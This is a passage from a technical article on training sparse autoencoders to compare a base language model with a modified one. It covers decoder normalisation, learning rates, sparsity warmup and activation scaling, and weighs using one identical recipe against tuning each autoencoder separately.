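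Later work has made these rankings less important. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs in seven architectures using the same code library. They scored the SAEs on eight measures, including how well single latents detect known concepts and how cleanly an SAE separates related concepts. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, a later variant of BatchTopK, reconstructed slightly worse than their competitors but did best on five of the eight measures.

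## Training settings that change the result: decoder norms, learning rate, warmup and normalisation

Training settings affect an audit mainly by changing how strongly training pushes towards sparsity and how many latents die. Excluding dead latents from the comparison doesn't fully correct for differences in how many die. If the baseline's SAE has 10,000 live latents, the modified model's has 7,000, and each latent can be matched with only one in the other SAE, at least 3,000 of the baseline's latents will have no match. They will look specific to the baseline even if the two models are identical.

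### The length of decoder directions

If nothing limits the decoder, a ReLU SAE can avoid the L1 penalty without becoming sparser. Take one latent, divide its encoder weights and bias by a number $a > 1$, and multiply its decoder direction by $a$. Its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same:

$$\frac{h_j}{a} \cdot (a\, d_j) = h_j d_j$$

The latent is active on the same tokens as before, but its penalty falls from $\lambda h_j$ to $\lambda h_j / a$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and $h_j = 2$, setting $a = 10$ reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.1.

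The most common solution is to fix the length of every decoder direction at one. *Gemma Scope* rescales the directions to length one after every update. It also removes the part of the gradient that points along the direction, before the optimiser uses it. For a direction $d$ of length one with gradient $g$, the remaining part is

$$g_\perp = g - (g \cdot d)\, d$$

The removed part could only change the length, and the rescaling would undo that. Leaving it in would still do some harm, because the Adam optimiser divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a large but useless component would make the useful steps smaller.

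A looser constraint lets each decoder direction have any length up to one. The L1 penalty pushes useful latents towards the full length, because a longer direction needs a smaller activation for the same output, but it doesn't push unused latents this way. The length can therefore help distinguish useful latents from unused ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention this option in their work on gated SAEs, but they expected no systematic effect on performance and kept the length at exactly one for simplicity.

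In April 2024, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic removed the constraint and put the decoder norm in the penalty instead:

$$\lambda \sum_j h_j \|d_j\|_2$$

Dividing $h_j$ by $a$ and multiplying $d_j$ by $a$ leaves this product unchanged, so the rescaling does not lower the loss. Any solution can be rescaled to have unit-length directions without changing either term of the loss. In theory, the best dictionaries are therefore the same as under the exact constraint, although training may take a different path because the optimiser also adjusts the lengths.

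An L0 penalty can't be avoided this way, since rescaling a latent doesn't change whether it is active. TopK has no penalty to avoid, but it ranks latents by activation. A latent whose decoder direction is twice as long as another's needs only half the activation to contribute as much, so it ranks lower than it should. Giving every direction the same length removes this distortion.

An auditor can match latents by decoder cosine or Pearson correlation even if the two SAEs used different rules for decoder norms, because neither measure depends on those norms. Activation strengths do depend on them, so she should multiply each activation by its latent's decoder norm before comparing strengths.

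It is hard to find a published experiment that changes only the decoder constraint. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, come fairly close. They trained small transformers to generate matched brackets, arithmetic expressions or simple English sentences, and then trained SAEs on them with four kinds of normalisation. To test an SAE, they inserted its reconstructions into the transformer and measured what percentage of the generated strings still followed the grammar:

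| Normalised | TopK: brackets | TopK: arithmetic | TopK: English | L1: brackets | L1: arithmetic | L1: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 0.01 | 33.3 | 0.3 |
| Inputs | 50.0 | 99.8 | 80.8 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Inputs and decoder, plus a learned offset | 3.5 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.06 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The second and third rows differ in the decoder normalisation and in the offset, a learned vector that the SAE adds to the input and subtracts from the output. Together, these two changes lowered the TopK SAEs' scores by 31 to 47 percentage points, but the table doesn't show which was responsible. The L1 SAEs improved slightly on two of the three languages. Each number is also an average over several widths and sparsity settings, so a normalisation may have scored badly because the chosen settings didn't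 suit it. Menon and colleagues saw no clear trend and concluded that SAEs are very sensitive to such choices.

### Learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. In an SAE, unlike in most neural networks, later updates may be unable to correct one that went too far. A single large update can lower a latent's bias so much that its pre-activation is negative on every token. The latent then receives no gradient from the main loss, so it stays inactive.

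Many recipes start with a low learning rate and raise it over the first thousand steps or so, because Adam's running averages are unreliable until they include enough batches. Some also lower the rate to zero towards the end of training. This lets the weights settle and should make latents less likely to die when they have little time to recover.

Adam usually uses momentum, so each step follows an average of recent gradients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues turned momentum off and got slightly better results, and *Gemma Scope* does the same. One plausible reason is that momentum keeps changing a latent's weights for several steps after its gradient has vanished, which could make a latent that has just stopped activating less likely to activate again.

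The gated experiments offer some evidence on the learning rate itself. The published results include 14 pairs of ReLU SAEs on Gemma-7B that share a site and a $\lambda$ but have learning rates of 0.00075 and 0.001. The lower rate left more latents alive in ten pairs and fewer in four. The gaps were sometimes very large in either direction, as these four pairs illustrate (an MLP is the feed-forward part of a transformer layer):

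| Site | $\lambda$ | Alive at 0.00075 | Alive at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 0.00003 | 35.6% | 3.1% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 0.00003 | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 0.00005 | 25.8% | 65.2% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 0.00008 | 10.2% | 73.1% |

The ten-to-four split is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance. Runs with the same listed settings also differed. Two ReLU SAEs on the MLP output at layer 20 had 53% and 66% of their latents alive. Two gated SAEs on the residual stream at layer 13, with the same width, $\lambda$ and learning rate, had L0s of 97 and 146. If those two had come from different models, an auditor might have reported that one model uses about 50% more features per token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the death of latents unpredictable. They saw no noticeable effect of the learning rate on the trade-off between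 sparsity and fidelity, so they didn't explore it further.

Other studies don't isolate the effect of the learning rate because they tune it together with $\lambda$. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on an image model over a grid of both settings and selected those whose latents best predicted known visual concepts. The selected ReLU SAE had an L0 of 379 and the selected Matryoshka SAE an L0 of 6.5. There is even less evidence on learning-rate decay. Published recipes differ in whether they use it, but also in many other ways.

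### Sparsity warmup

Sparsity warmup raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero to its final value during the first part of training. The reason is that latents start out pointing in random directions, each of which explains very little of any activation.

The L1 cutoff gives a rough idea of the problem. Let $s$ be how far the activation vector extends along a latent's direction. If the vector has length one and 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has an $s$ of about

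$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the cutoff of $\lambda/2$ is 0.1. A trained latent that matches a feature of strength 0.3 is well above this cutoff, but for a random latent the best activation is zero on almost every token. Applying the full penalty from the start can therefore make latents inactive before they align with a feature. Warming $\lambda$ up from near zero gives them time to align. The same problem occurs with JumpReLU, where the cutoff is about $\sqrt{\lambda}$. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty to warm up.

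This explanation is plausible, but no published experiment seems to vary only the sparsity warmup and count the dead latents. The closest evidence is a remark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Its L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents as long as $\lambda$ rose linearly at the start. This suggests that SAEs without warmup did worse, but the paper shows no comparison.

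The same study also shows that warmup isn't always necessary, since its JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without it. Their thresholds started at 1, well below the average feature strength of 4 to 5, so most latents could probably be trained before the penalty raised the thresholds. *Gemma Scope*, by contrast, warms up the penalty of its JumpReLU SAEs over 10,000 steps. Auditors have no measurement of warmup's effect that would let them correct for a difference, so it is safest to use the same schedule for both models.

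### Initial weights and remedies for dead latents

Many recipes start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent detects the same direction that it writes. Suppose that only one latent is active, with a direction $d$ of length one and an activation of $z$. The squared error is

$$\|x - z d\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot x) + z^2$$

If the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder and the biases are zero, $z$ equals $d \cdot x$ whenever that is positive, so the latent reduces the error by $(d \cdot x)^2$. If the encoder starts out unrelated to the decoder, $d \cdot x$ is negative on about half of the tokens where the latent fires. The latent increases the error on those tokens, and training begins by pushing its activation down. Karvonen and colleagues found the transposed start important for avoiding dead latents but give no figures. Gao and colleagues combined it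 with AuxK, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

In the gated SAE experiments, the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its normal value each time dead latents were resampled, then returned to normal over 1,000 steps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that resampling raised both L0 and reconstruction quality, which made it difficult to compare settings. An SAE's L0 and reconstruction quality can therefore depend on how recently its latents were resampled. An auditor who resamples latents should do so at the same steps for both models and stop well before the end of training.

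Auxiliary losses such as AuxK avoid these sudden jumps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested two versions on Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the full dictionary's error. The new version trains each dead latent on the error left by its own part, which is much larger than the full dictionary's error for the first 128 latents. The new version produced fewer dead latents and better SAEs, especially at a low L0.

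Their experiments also show that a remedy that works at one L0 can fail at another. Even with an auxiliary loss, the number of dead BatchTopK latents rose when L0 fell to 15. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive over the window of tokens the researchers checked. The number of dead latents depends partly on the length of that window, which an auditor should keep the same for both models.

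### The scale of the activations

According to *Gemma Scope*, the typical length of the activation vector varies by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites within a model. This length can also differ between models. The earlier example doubled the activations, but the same argument applies to scaling them by any factor $c$.

Suppose that the modified model's activations are $c$ times the baseline's. An SAE that reconstructs the baseline's activations will reconstruct the modified model's equally well if its biases, and any thresholds, are multiplied by $c$. Its latent activations then also grow by a factor of $c$. The loss with an L1 penalty becomes

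$$c^2\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda c\,\|h\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\|h\|_1\right)$$

The factor $c^2$ in front has no effect on which weights are best, so the penalty acts like one of $\lambda/c$ on the baseline. An L0 penalty counts active latents, and that count doesn't grow with $c$:

$$c^2\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_0 = c^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\|h\|_0\right)$$

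It therefore acts like $\lambda/c^2$. A gated SAE behaves like the L1 case, because both of its squared errors grow by $c^2$ and its penalty by $c$. The loss of a TopK SAE consists only of squared errors, so $k$ has the same effect at every scale.

With $c = 2$ and the penalties from the earlier two-token example, the effects are:

| Rule | Acts like | Cutoff for the baseline | Cutoff for the modified model, in baseline units | $\lambda$ that would undo the effect |
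|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or gated, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.0125$ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| TopK or BatchTopK | no change | set by rank | set by rank | none needed |

The cutoff halves under both kinds of penalty, but correcting it takes twice the $\lambda$ for L1 and four times the $\lambda$ for L0.

Normalisation makes these corrections unnecessary. Karvonen et al. and *Gemma Scope* divide the activations by a constant so that their mean squared length is one, and build the constant into the SAE's weights after training. If the auditor computes this constant separately for each model, $c$ cancels exactly.

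For their ReLU SAEs on the larger models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead divided the squared error by the mean length of the activations, $m$. This mean also grows by a factor of $c$, so the loss becomes

$$\frac{c^2\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{c\,m} + \lambda c\,\|h\|_1 = c\left(\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{m} + \lambda\|h\|_1\right)$$

and $\lambda$ keeps its meaning. The method works for an L1 penalty, but an L0 penalty would need division by the mean squared length. Their code also divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for Gemma-7B. A $\lambda$ of 0.0005 for their gated SAEs on that model therefore corresponds to about 1.5 in the loss formulas used here. An auditor who copies a $\lambda$ from a paper needs to copy the paper's definition of the loss as well.

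The scale of the activations affects more than the penalty. JumpReLU's bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is an absolute width, so if the activations double, it covers half as large a range relative to them. Scale also affects which learning rate is suitable, even for TopK. Adam's steps stay about the same size however large the gradients are, but if the activations are $c$ times as large, the biases must be too, so they take longer to reach their final values. Normalising the activations corrects both problems.

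Normalising each model's activations separately can't correct a change that affects only some features. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles the strength of one common feature, which raises the mean squared length of the activations from 5 to 17. Another feature has a strength of 1 in both models. After normalisation, its strength is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ in the baseline and $1/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.24$ in the modified model. A JumpReLU SAE with $\lambda = 0.1$ has a cutoff of about 0.32, so it keeps the feature in the baseline and drops it in the modified model, a false difference created by the normalisation. Dividing both models' activations by the baseline's normalisation constant would avoid this, but would leave any overall change of scale uncorrected. A few extremely large activations can weaken all the other features in the same way.

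A shift in the mean activation has a similar effect because it increases the mean squared length, even though the decoder bias can reconstruct the mean without using any latents. Subtracting the mean before computing the constant would prevent this. Either way, the auditor should report both models' constants, because a large gap between them is a difference between the models.

Menon and colleagues' results partly fit this account. Normalising only the inputs made almost no difference to TopK on brackets and arithmetic, but cut the L1 SAEs' arithmetic score from 33% to almost zero. This would be expected if normalisation shrank the activations, making the same $\lambda$ effectively stronger. The account doesn't explain why TopK lost 12 points on English.

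### Four published recipes

The recipes below differ in almost every setting. A dash marks a setting for which the paper gives no value.

| Setting | Karvonen and colleagues | *Gemma Scope* | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures | seven | JumpReLU | ReLU and gated | five |
| Activation scale | mean squared length 1 | mean squared length 1 | unscaled; error divided by mean length for most ReLU SAEs | –; mean length 28 |
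| Decoder directions | ReLU: Anthropic's 2024 recipe | length 1, with gradient projection | length 1 | L1: Anthropic's 2024 recipe |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00007 | gated 0.0003; ReLU 0.0003 to 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Learning-rate warmup | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | yes, length – | – |
| Learning-rate decay | last 20% | – | – | last third |
| Adam momentum ($\beta_1$) | – | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sparsity warmup | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | – | L1: first third; JumpReLU: none |
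| Batch size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Training tokens | 500 million | 4 to 16 billion | about 1.2 billion on Gemma-7B | 200 million artificial samples |
| Against dead latents | transposed start | transposed start | resampling | BatchTopK: AuxK |

These differences make it risky to compare a published SAE for one model with a published SAE for another, even if both have the same architecture, width and L0. Settings that look alike can also differ in practice, because papers usually give warmups in steps, and a step covers as many tokens as the batch contains. The sparsity warmups convert as follows:

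| Recipe | Calculation | Tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 5,000 × 2,048 | about 10 million | 2% |
| *Gemma Scope*, 8 billion tokens | 10,000 × 4,096 | about 41 million | 0.5% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, L1 | a third of 200 million | about 67 million | 33% |

*Gemma Scope*'s warmup is twice as long as the first recipe's in steps and four times as long in tokens, but a quarter as long as a share of training. It isn't clear which of these matters most for keeping latents alive. If an auditor halves the batch size for the larger model's SAE to save memory, but keeps the warmup at 5,000 steps for both models, that SAE will reach the full penalty after half as many tokens as the other.

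## The case for one identical recipe

An auditor can avoid mismatched settings by training both SAEs with the same recipe. The main argument for doing so is that an SAE works like a measuring instrument. If a doctor weighs a patient on one scale before a treatment and on a different scale afterwards, she can't tell how much of the change comes from the patient. Similarly, if the baseline's SAE has 16,384 latents and the modified model's has 32,768, a latent that appears only in the second SAE may reflect something new in the model or just the larger dictionary. If the widths are equal, the auditor can rule out a difference in dictionary size as the cause.

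A fixed recipe also limits how far the auditor can steer the result, even unintentionally. A recipe has a dozen or more settings and she has no correct answer to check against, so she could keep adjusting until an interesting difference appears. Suppose that the two models don't differ at all, and that each recipe has a 5% chance of producing a convincing false difference. If she tries 20 recipes and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is

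$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Recipes applied to the same two models would probably share some errors, which would lower this figure, but it would still be above 5%. If she publishes the recipe before training either SAE, she gets one attempt, and others can check that she followed the recipe.

Finally, a shared recipe can include the training text and its order. Both SAEs then train on the same amount of Arabic and code, for example, and at the same learning rates. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) kept the order the same when they trained many SAEs on one model, so the SAEs differed only in their initial weights.

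Two SAEs trained with the same recipe still differ, so sharing a recipe is not quite like using the same scale. To measure two models with the same instrument, an auditor has to apply one trained SAE to both. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on 817 mathematical examples. 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change in latent activations. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random latents did not. The method depends on each latent keeping its meaning after fine-tuning. An auditor who also wants latents for new features has to train a second SAE, and can then keep only the recipe the same.

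### Identical recipes in practice

Many researchers follow this rule without arguing for it. Wang and colleagues gave every SAE on Pythia and Mamba the same width, and *DLM-Scope* used identical settings for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied one TopK recipe to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues varied only architecture, width and sparsity, and kept everything else fixed, including the order of the data. But they were comparing SAE architectures, so their practice doesn't show that identical settings are fair to two different models.

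### A trained and a random GPT-2

One way to test a fixed recipe is to apply it to two models known to differ. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same hyperparameters on GPT-2 and on an untrained copy with random weights, then measured how reliably each latent reappeared when only the seed changed.

For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they counted how many of $N$ other SAEs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

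$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j \, \langle d_i, d_j^{(k)} \rangle \geq 0.7\Big]$$

They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Their main experiment on the trained GPT-2 used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On the random GPT-2, the stable fraction fell sharply and unstable latents dominated, across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

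Automatic interpretation did not reliably separate the models. In this method, a language model describes a latent based on passages that activate it, and an evaluator model uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from the random GPT-2 could still score highly. An auditor who relied on these scores could have concluded that the random model had many meaningful features.

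Heap and colleagues had found the same problem in the Pythia models. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, although the randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. A better indicator was the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent, which is low if the latent responds to only one or a few different tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, which probably explains how a random model can score well.

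Training both SAEs with the same recipe also can't correct a fault they share. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with random constraints on their directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four architectures recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. If both SAEs in an audit miss most of the features, the auditor may overlook a large difference between the models.

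The GPT-2 control is encouraging, but it is an easy test because training a model from scratch changes it far more than fine-tuning does. The control doesn't show that a fixed recipe can detect the smaller differences auditors look for. The random model might also have had more stable latents with another $k$, so part of the measured gap could come from how well the recipe suited each model.

### What "identical" means

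If two models differ in size, tokenizer or activation scale, an auditor can't hold everything equal at once:

| What the auditor holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Width | latents per activation dimension |
| Expansion factor (latents per dimension) | width, and training examples per latent |
| Raw $\lambda$ | strength of the penalty relative to the activations |
| $\lambda$ after normalisation | the constant that divides each model's activations |
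| Training steps | tokens, if the batch sizes differ |
| Training tokens | amount of text, if the tokenizers differ; compute, if the widths differ |

Using the same expansion factor for two models can give their SAEs different widths. If one model has 512 dimensions and the other 768, an expansion factor of 64 gives the smaller model's SAE 32,768 latents and the larger model's 49,152. Wider SAEs tend to split general latents into more specific ones, so the larger model may appear to make finer distinctions only because its SAE is wider. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption worsened with width in every architecture they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its role. For example, a latent for words that start with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

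Equal widths avoid this, but they give the larger model fewer latents per dimension. If the larger model represents more features than the smaller one, its SAE has to merge or omit more of them. The fair choice therefore depends on how many features each model represents, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

Heap and colleagues' recipe illustrates how much this can matter. Their expansion factor of 64 gives 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096. With 100 million training tokens and a $k$ of 32, the average number of activations per latent is

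$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \times 32}{32{,}768} \approx 98{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100{,}000{,}000 \times 32}{262{,}144} \approx 12{,}000$$

The larger SAE thus had an eighth as many training examples per latent. Interpretation scores rose with model size, and Heap and colleagues suspect this was because latents become more specific in larger SAEs. Their comparison of trained and randomised versions of the same model avoids the problem because both versions have the same number of dimensions.

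The sparsity penalty raises a similar question because, by the earlier scaling argument, the same raw $\lambda$ is weaker for a model with larger activations. Karvonen and colleagues normalise the activations partly so that settings transfer better between models. If the auditor does this, she applies the same procedure to both models, but it divides their activations by different constants. If she still counts that as an identical recipe, it is harder to distinguish from separate tuning, because "choose $\lambda$ so that L0 is 50" is also a procedure that she can apply to both models.

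Equal training length is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean equal steps, tokens or compute. Two SAEs trained for the same number of steps can be trained on different numbers of tokens, as with the warmup schedules, and a wider SAE uses more compute on the same number of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues kept the tokens equal, so compute grew in proportion to width. To keep compute equal instead, an auditor would have to train an SAE of twice the width on half as many tokens.

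Most of these conflicts disappear when an auditor compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the two normally have the same dimensions and tokenizer. They also disappear for Wang and colleagues' pair, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both models have 768 dimensions, so SAEs of equal width have the same expansion factor.

### Pythia and Mamba with different recipes

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M without using the same recipe for both. Mamba compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token. They wanted to know whether this compression limits the features Mamba represents.

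For Pythia they used a public SAE with 32,768 latents, or 64 per dimension. They found no suitable public SAE for Mamba, so they trained one with an L1 penalty and 12,288 latents, or 16 per dimension. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded the set of tokens $A$ on which each latent was active. For each Mamba latent $m$, they then found the Pythia latent $p$ with the highest Jaccard similarity:

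$$J(m,p) = \frac{|A_m \cap A_p|}{|A_m \cup A_p|}$$

All but three of the Mamba latents had a match above 0.35, which Nagaraj and colleagues took as preliminary evidence that the two architectures learn nearly the same features. One of the three exceptions responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish phrase. Its closest Pythia match responded only to line breaks after timestamps in tables. The researchers called the Mamba latent a "junk drawer" and suggested that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated patterns.

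They acknowledge that the unequal widths could affect both findings. Pythia's larger dictionary gives each Mamba latent more candidate matches, which may inflate the similarity. Mamba's smaller dictionary alone could produce junk drawers, because an SAE with too few latents has to combine features. They argue that the combination is too orderly to be explained by dictionary size, since it involves boundaries and formatting instead of arbitrary patterns. They take this as evidence that the model's architecture determines the grouping independently of dictionary size.

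This reply is weak, because a dictionary that is too small should also combine features in an orderly way. Training minimises reconstruction error, and merging features with similar directions adds less error than merging unrelated ones. Suvorikova and colleagues also list among the known problems of SAEs that correlated features distort narrow dictionaries. We would therefore expect orderly merging under either explanation. The evidence is also a single pair of latents, and capital letters in a Spanish phrase are not clearly a case of formatting.

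Other evidence only partly supports the idea that features don't depend on dictionary size. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs with expansion factors of 8 and 16 on a model of chemical structures. At layer 1, over 80% of the smaller SAE's latents matched a latent in the larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But stability varied with depth, so this result may not apply to the middle layers that Nagaraj and colleagues used. Even if every latent in a small dictionary reappears in a larger one, the larger one can still contain separate latents for features that the small one combines.

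Nagaraj and colleagues concede that their argument is qualitative, and they present the junk drawer as a hypothesis to be tested with SAEs of matching size. Training an SAE with 12,288 latents on Pythia would be a useful test. If it also contained junk drawers, Mamba's architecture would no longer be needed to explain them. Giving both SAEs an expansion factor of 64 would be less decisive, because Mamba's SAE would then be the wider one, with 49,152 latents to Pythia's 32,768.

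The finding that nearly all latents match could also result from how often the latents fire. The highest similarity was 0.41, so even the best pair was active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either latent. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their cutoffs from the observed range and acknowledge that they had no measure of the similarity expected by chance, which could be high. If a Pythia latent is active on almost every token, its Jaccard similarity with any Mamba latent is roughly the share of tokens on which the Mamba latent is active. Mamba latents that each fired on 35% to 41% of tokens would then all count as matched, whatever they represented. The paper gives no L0 for either SAE, so readers can't rule this out.

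### The assumption behind a common recipe

Using the same recipe for both models cancels the recipe effect $\beta_r$ but not the model-by-recipe interaction $\gamma_{m,r}$. Averaging over several seeds reduces seed noise but doesn't affect the interaction. To attribute the remaining difference to the models, an auditor has to assume that the recipe affects both equally.

The assumption can fail because of how the auditor chose the recipe. If she picked a learning rate and $\lambda$ that worked well on the baseline, she tuned the recipe to that model. The modified model's SAE may then have more dead latents or a higher FVU because the settings suit it less well. Publishing the recipe in advance keeps her from trying recipes until one shows a difference, but it doesn't prevent this bias.

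Wang and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, in which researchers should vary the SAE's initial weights, batch size, learning rate, training tokens and data order on the same activations, and confirm that the SAEs mostly learn similar features. In their main comparison, however, the second set of Pythia SAEs differed from the first only in its seed, so it can't show whether changing the learning rate, for instance, would affect Pythia and Mamba equally.

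## The case for tuning each autoencoder separately

A training recipe usually comes from trial and error on one model. If that model was the baseline, the recipe may be close to the best possible there and poor on the modified model. The modified model's SAE may then have more dead latents or miss more weak features, and the auditor will mistake the SAE's faults for properties of the model.

Separate tuning keeps the way of choosing settings the same and lets the settings differ. If the baseline $b$ has recipe $r$ and the modified model $m$ has recipe $r'$, the observed difference is, in the earlier notation,

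$$(\alpha_m - \alpha_b) + \big[(\beta_{r'} + \gamma_{m,r'}) - (\beta_r + \gamma_{b,r})\big] + (\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_b)$$

With separate tuning, $\beta$ no longer cancels exactly, as it does with a shared recipe. The comparison instead depends on the whole bracket being small when both SAEs work about equally well.

### Settings that did not carry over

Many latents died in early runs on the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues cut the widths of their two kinds of SAE to 32,768 and 49,152 latents, a quarter of the usual size.

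The sparsity penalty didn't carry over between layers either. These three gated SAEs on Gemma-7B's residual stream have the same width, learning rate and $\lambda$ (0.001):

| Layer | L0 | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 96% |
| 20 | 8.2 | 96% |
| 27 | 54.4 | 34% |

Some of this probably reflects the scale of the activations, which normalisation would correct. But scale can't explain every such case. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) lists the $\lambda$ that ReLU SAEs needed to reach three values of L0, on the image model CLIP ViT-B/16 and on a second model with the same expansion factor:

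| Target L0 | $\lambda$ for CLIP | $\lambda$ for the second model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 0.00010 | 0.000085 | 0.85 |
| 128 | 0.000075 | 0.000056 | 0.75 |

The ratio falls by almost a third across the rows, but it would be constant if the two models differed only in scale. A single conversion factor therefore fails here, as it did for JumpReLU on GPT-2 and Gemma. The autoencoder's width also affects the L0 that a given $\lambda$ produces. On CLIP, a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 gave an L0 of about 64 with an expansion factor of 4 and about 128 with a factor of 16.

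Beattie and colleagues assumed such differences and repeated their sweep of learning rate and sparsity for every setting they studied, with 24 combinations for ReLU SAEs. In a comparison of two image models, the best SAE had an L0 of 64 for DINOv3 and 128 for Perception Encoder. DINOv3's SAE had a latent that detected the concept reasonably well for 58% of the labelled concepts, compared with 9% for Perception Encoder's. Because they tuned sparsity for both models, a $k$ that suited only DINOv3 can't explain this gap. A critic could still object that they picked the architecture for its results on DINOv3.

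These examples involve different layers or unrelated models. A small sweep on both a base model and its fine-tuned version would show whether they need different settings too.

### Four possible targets

An auditor who tunes two SAEs separately needs a target that makes them comparable. The most common target is equal L0, which means both SAEs use the same number of latents to explain a token. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, sweeps four values of $\lambda$ for its ReLU SAEs to compare methods at matched L0.

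Equal L0 is a natural choice if both models represent about the same number of features per token. If one model represents more, its SAE has to leave more out. Equal L0 also doesn't make the SAEs equally reliable. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of about 64 on several models, using five seeds for each. Between seeds, the sharing rate over the whole dictionary was 46.5% on GPT-2 and 66.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, so an auditor can't expect the same sharing rate for every pair of SAEs with an L0 of 64.

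Another target is equal FVU, so that both dictionaries explain the same share of the variance. One dominant direction can distort this share, and changing L0 to match it can leave the two dictionaries with different numbers of live latents. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs with a lower $k$, which sets L0, took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they were wide, and that some never revived them all.

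A third possibility is to match how well each language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. This gives most weight to the errors that affect the model's output. *Aligned Training* uses the score that Gao and colleagues criticised, under the name of recovered cross-entropy:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstructions, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. The same score can correspond to different increases in loss because $H_0$ varies. On Gemma-7B, two of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ReLU SAEs scored 97.69%, but the one at layer 13 raised the loss by 0.64 and the one at layer 20 raised it by 0.39. Their scores match because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss much more at layer 13. Matching SAEs on the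 increase in loss avoids this problem. Neither measure detects errors in features that have no effect on the predictions for the chosen text.

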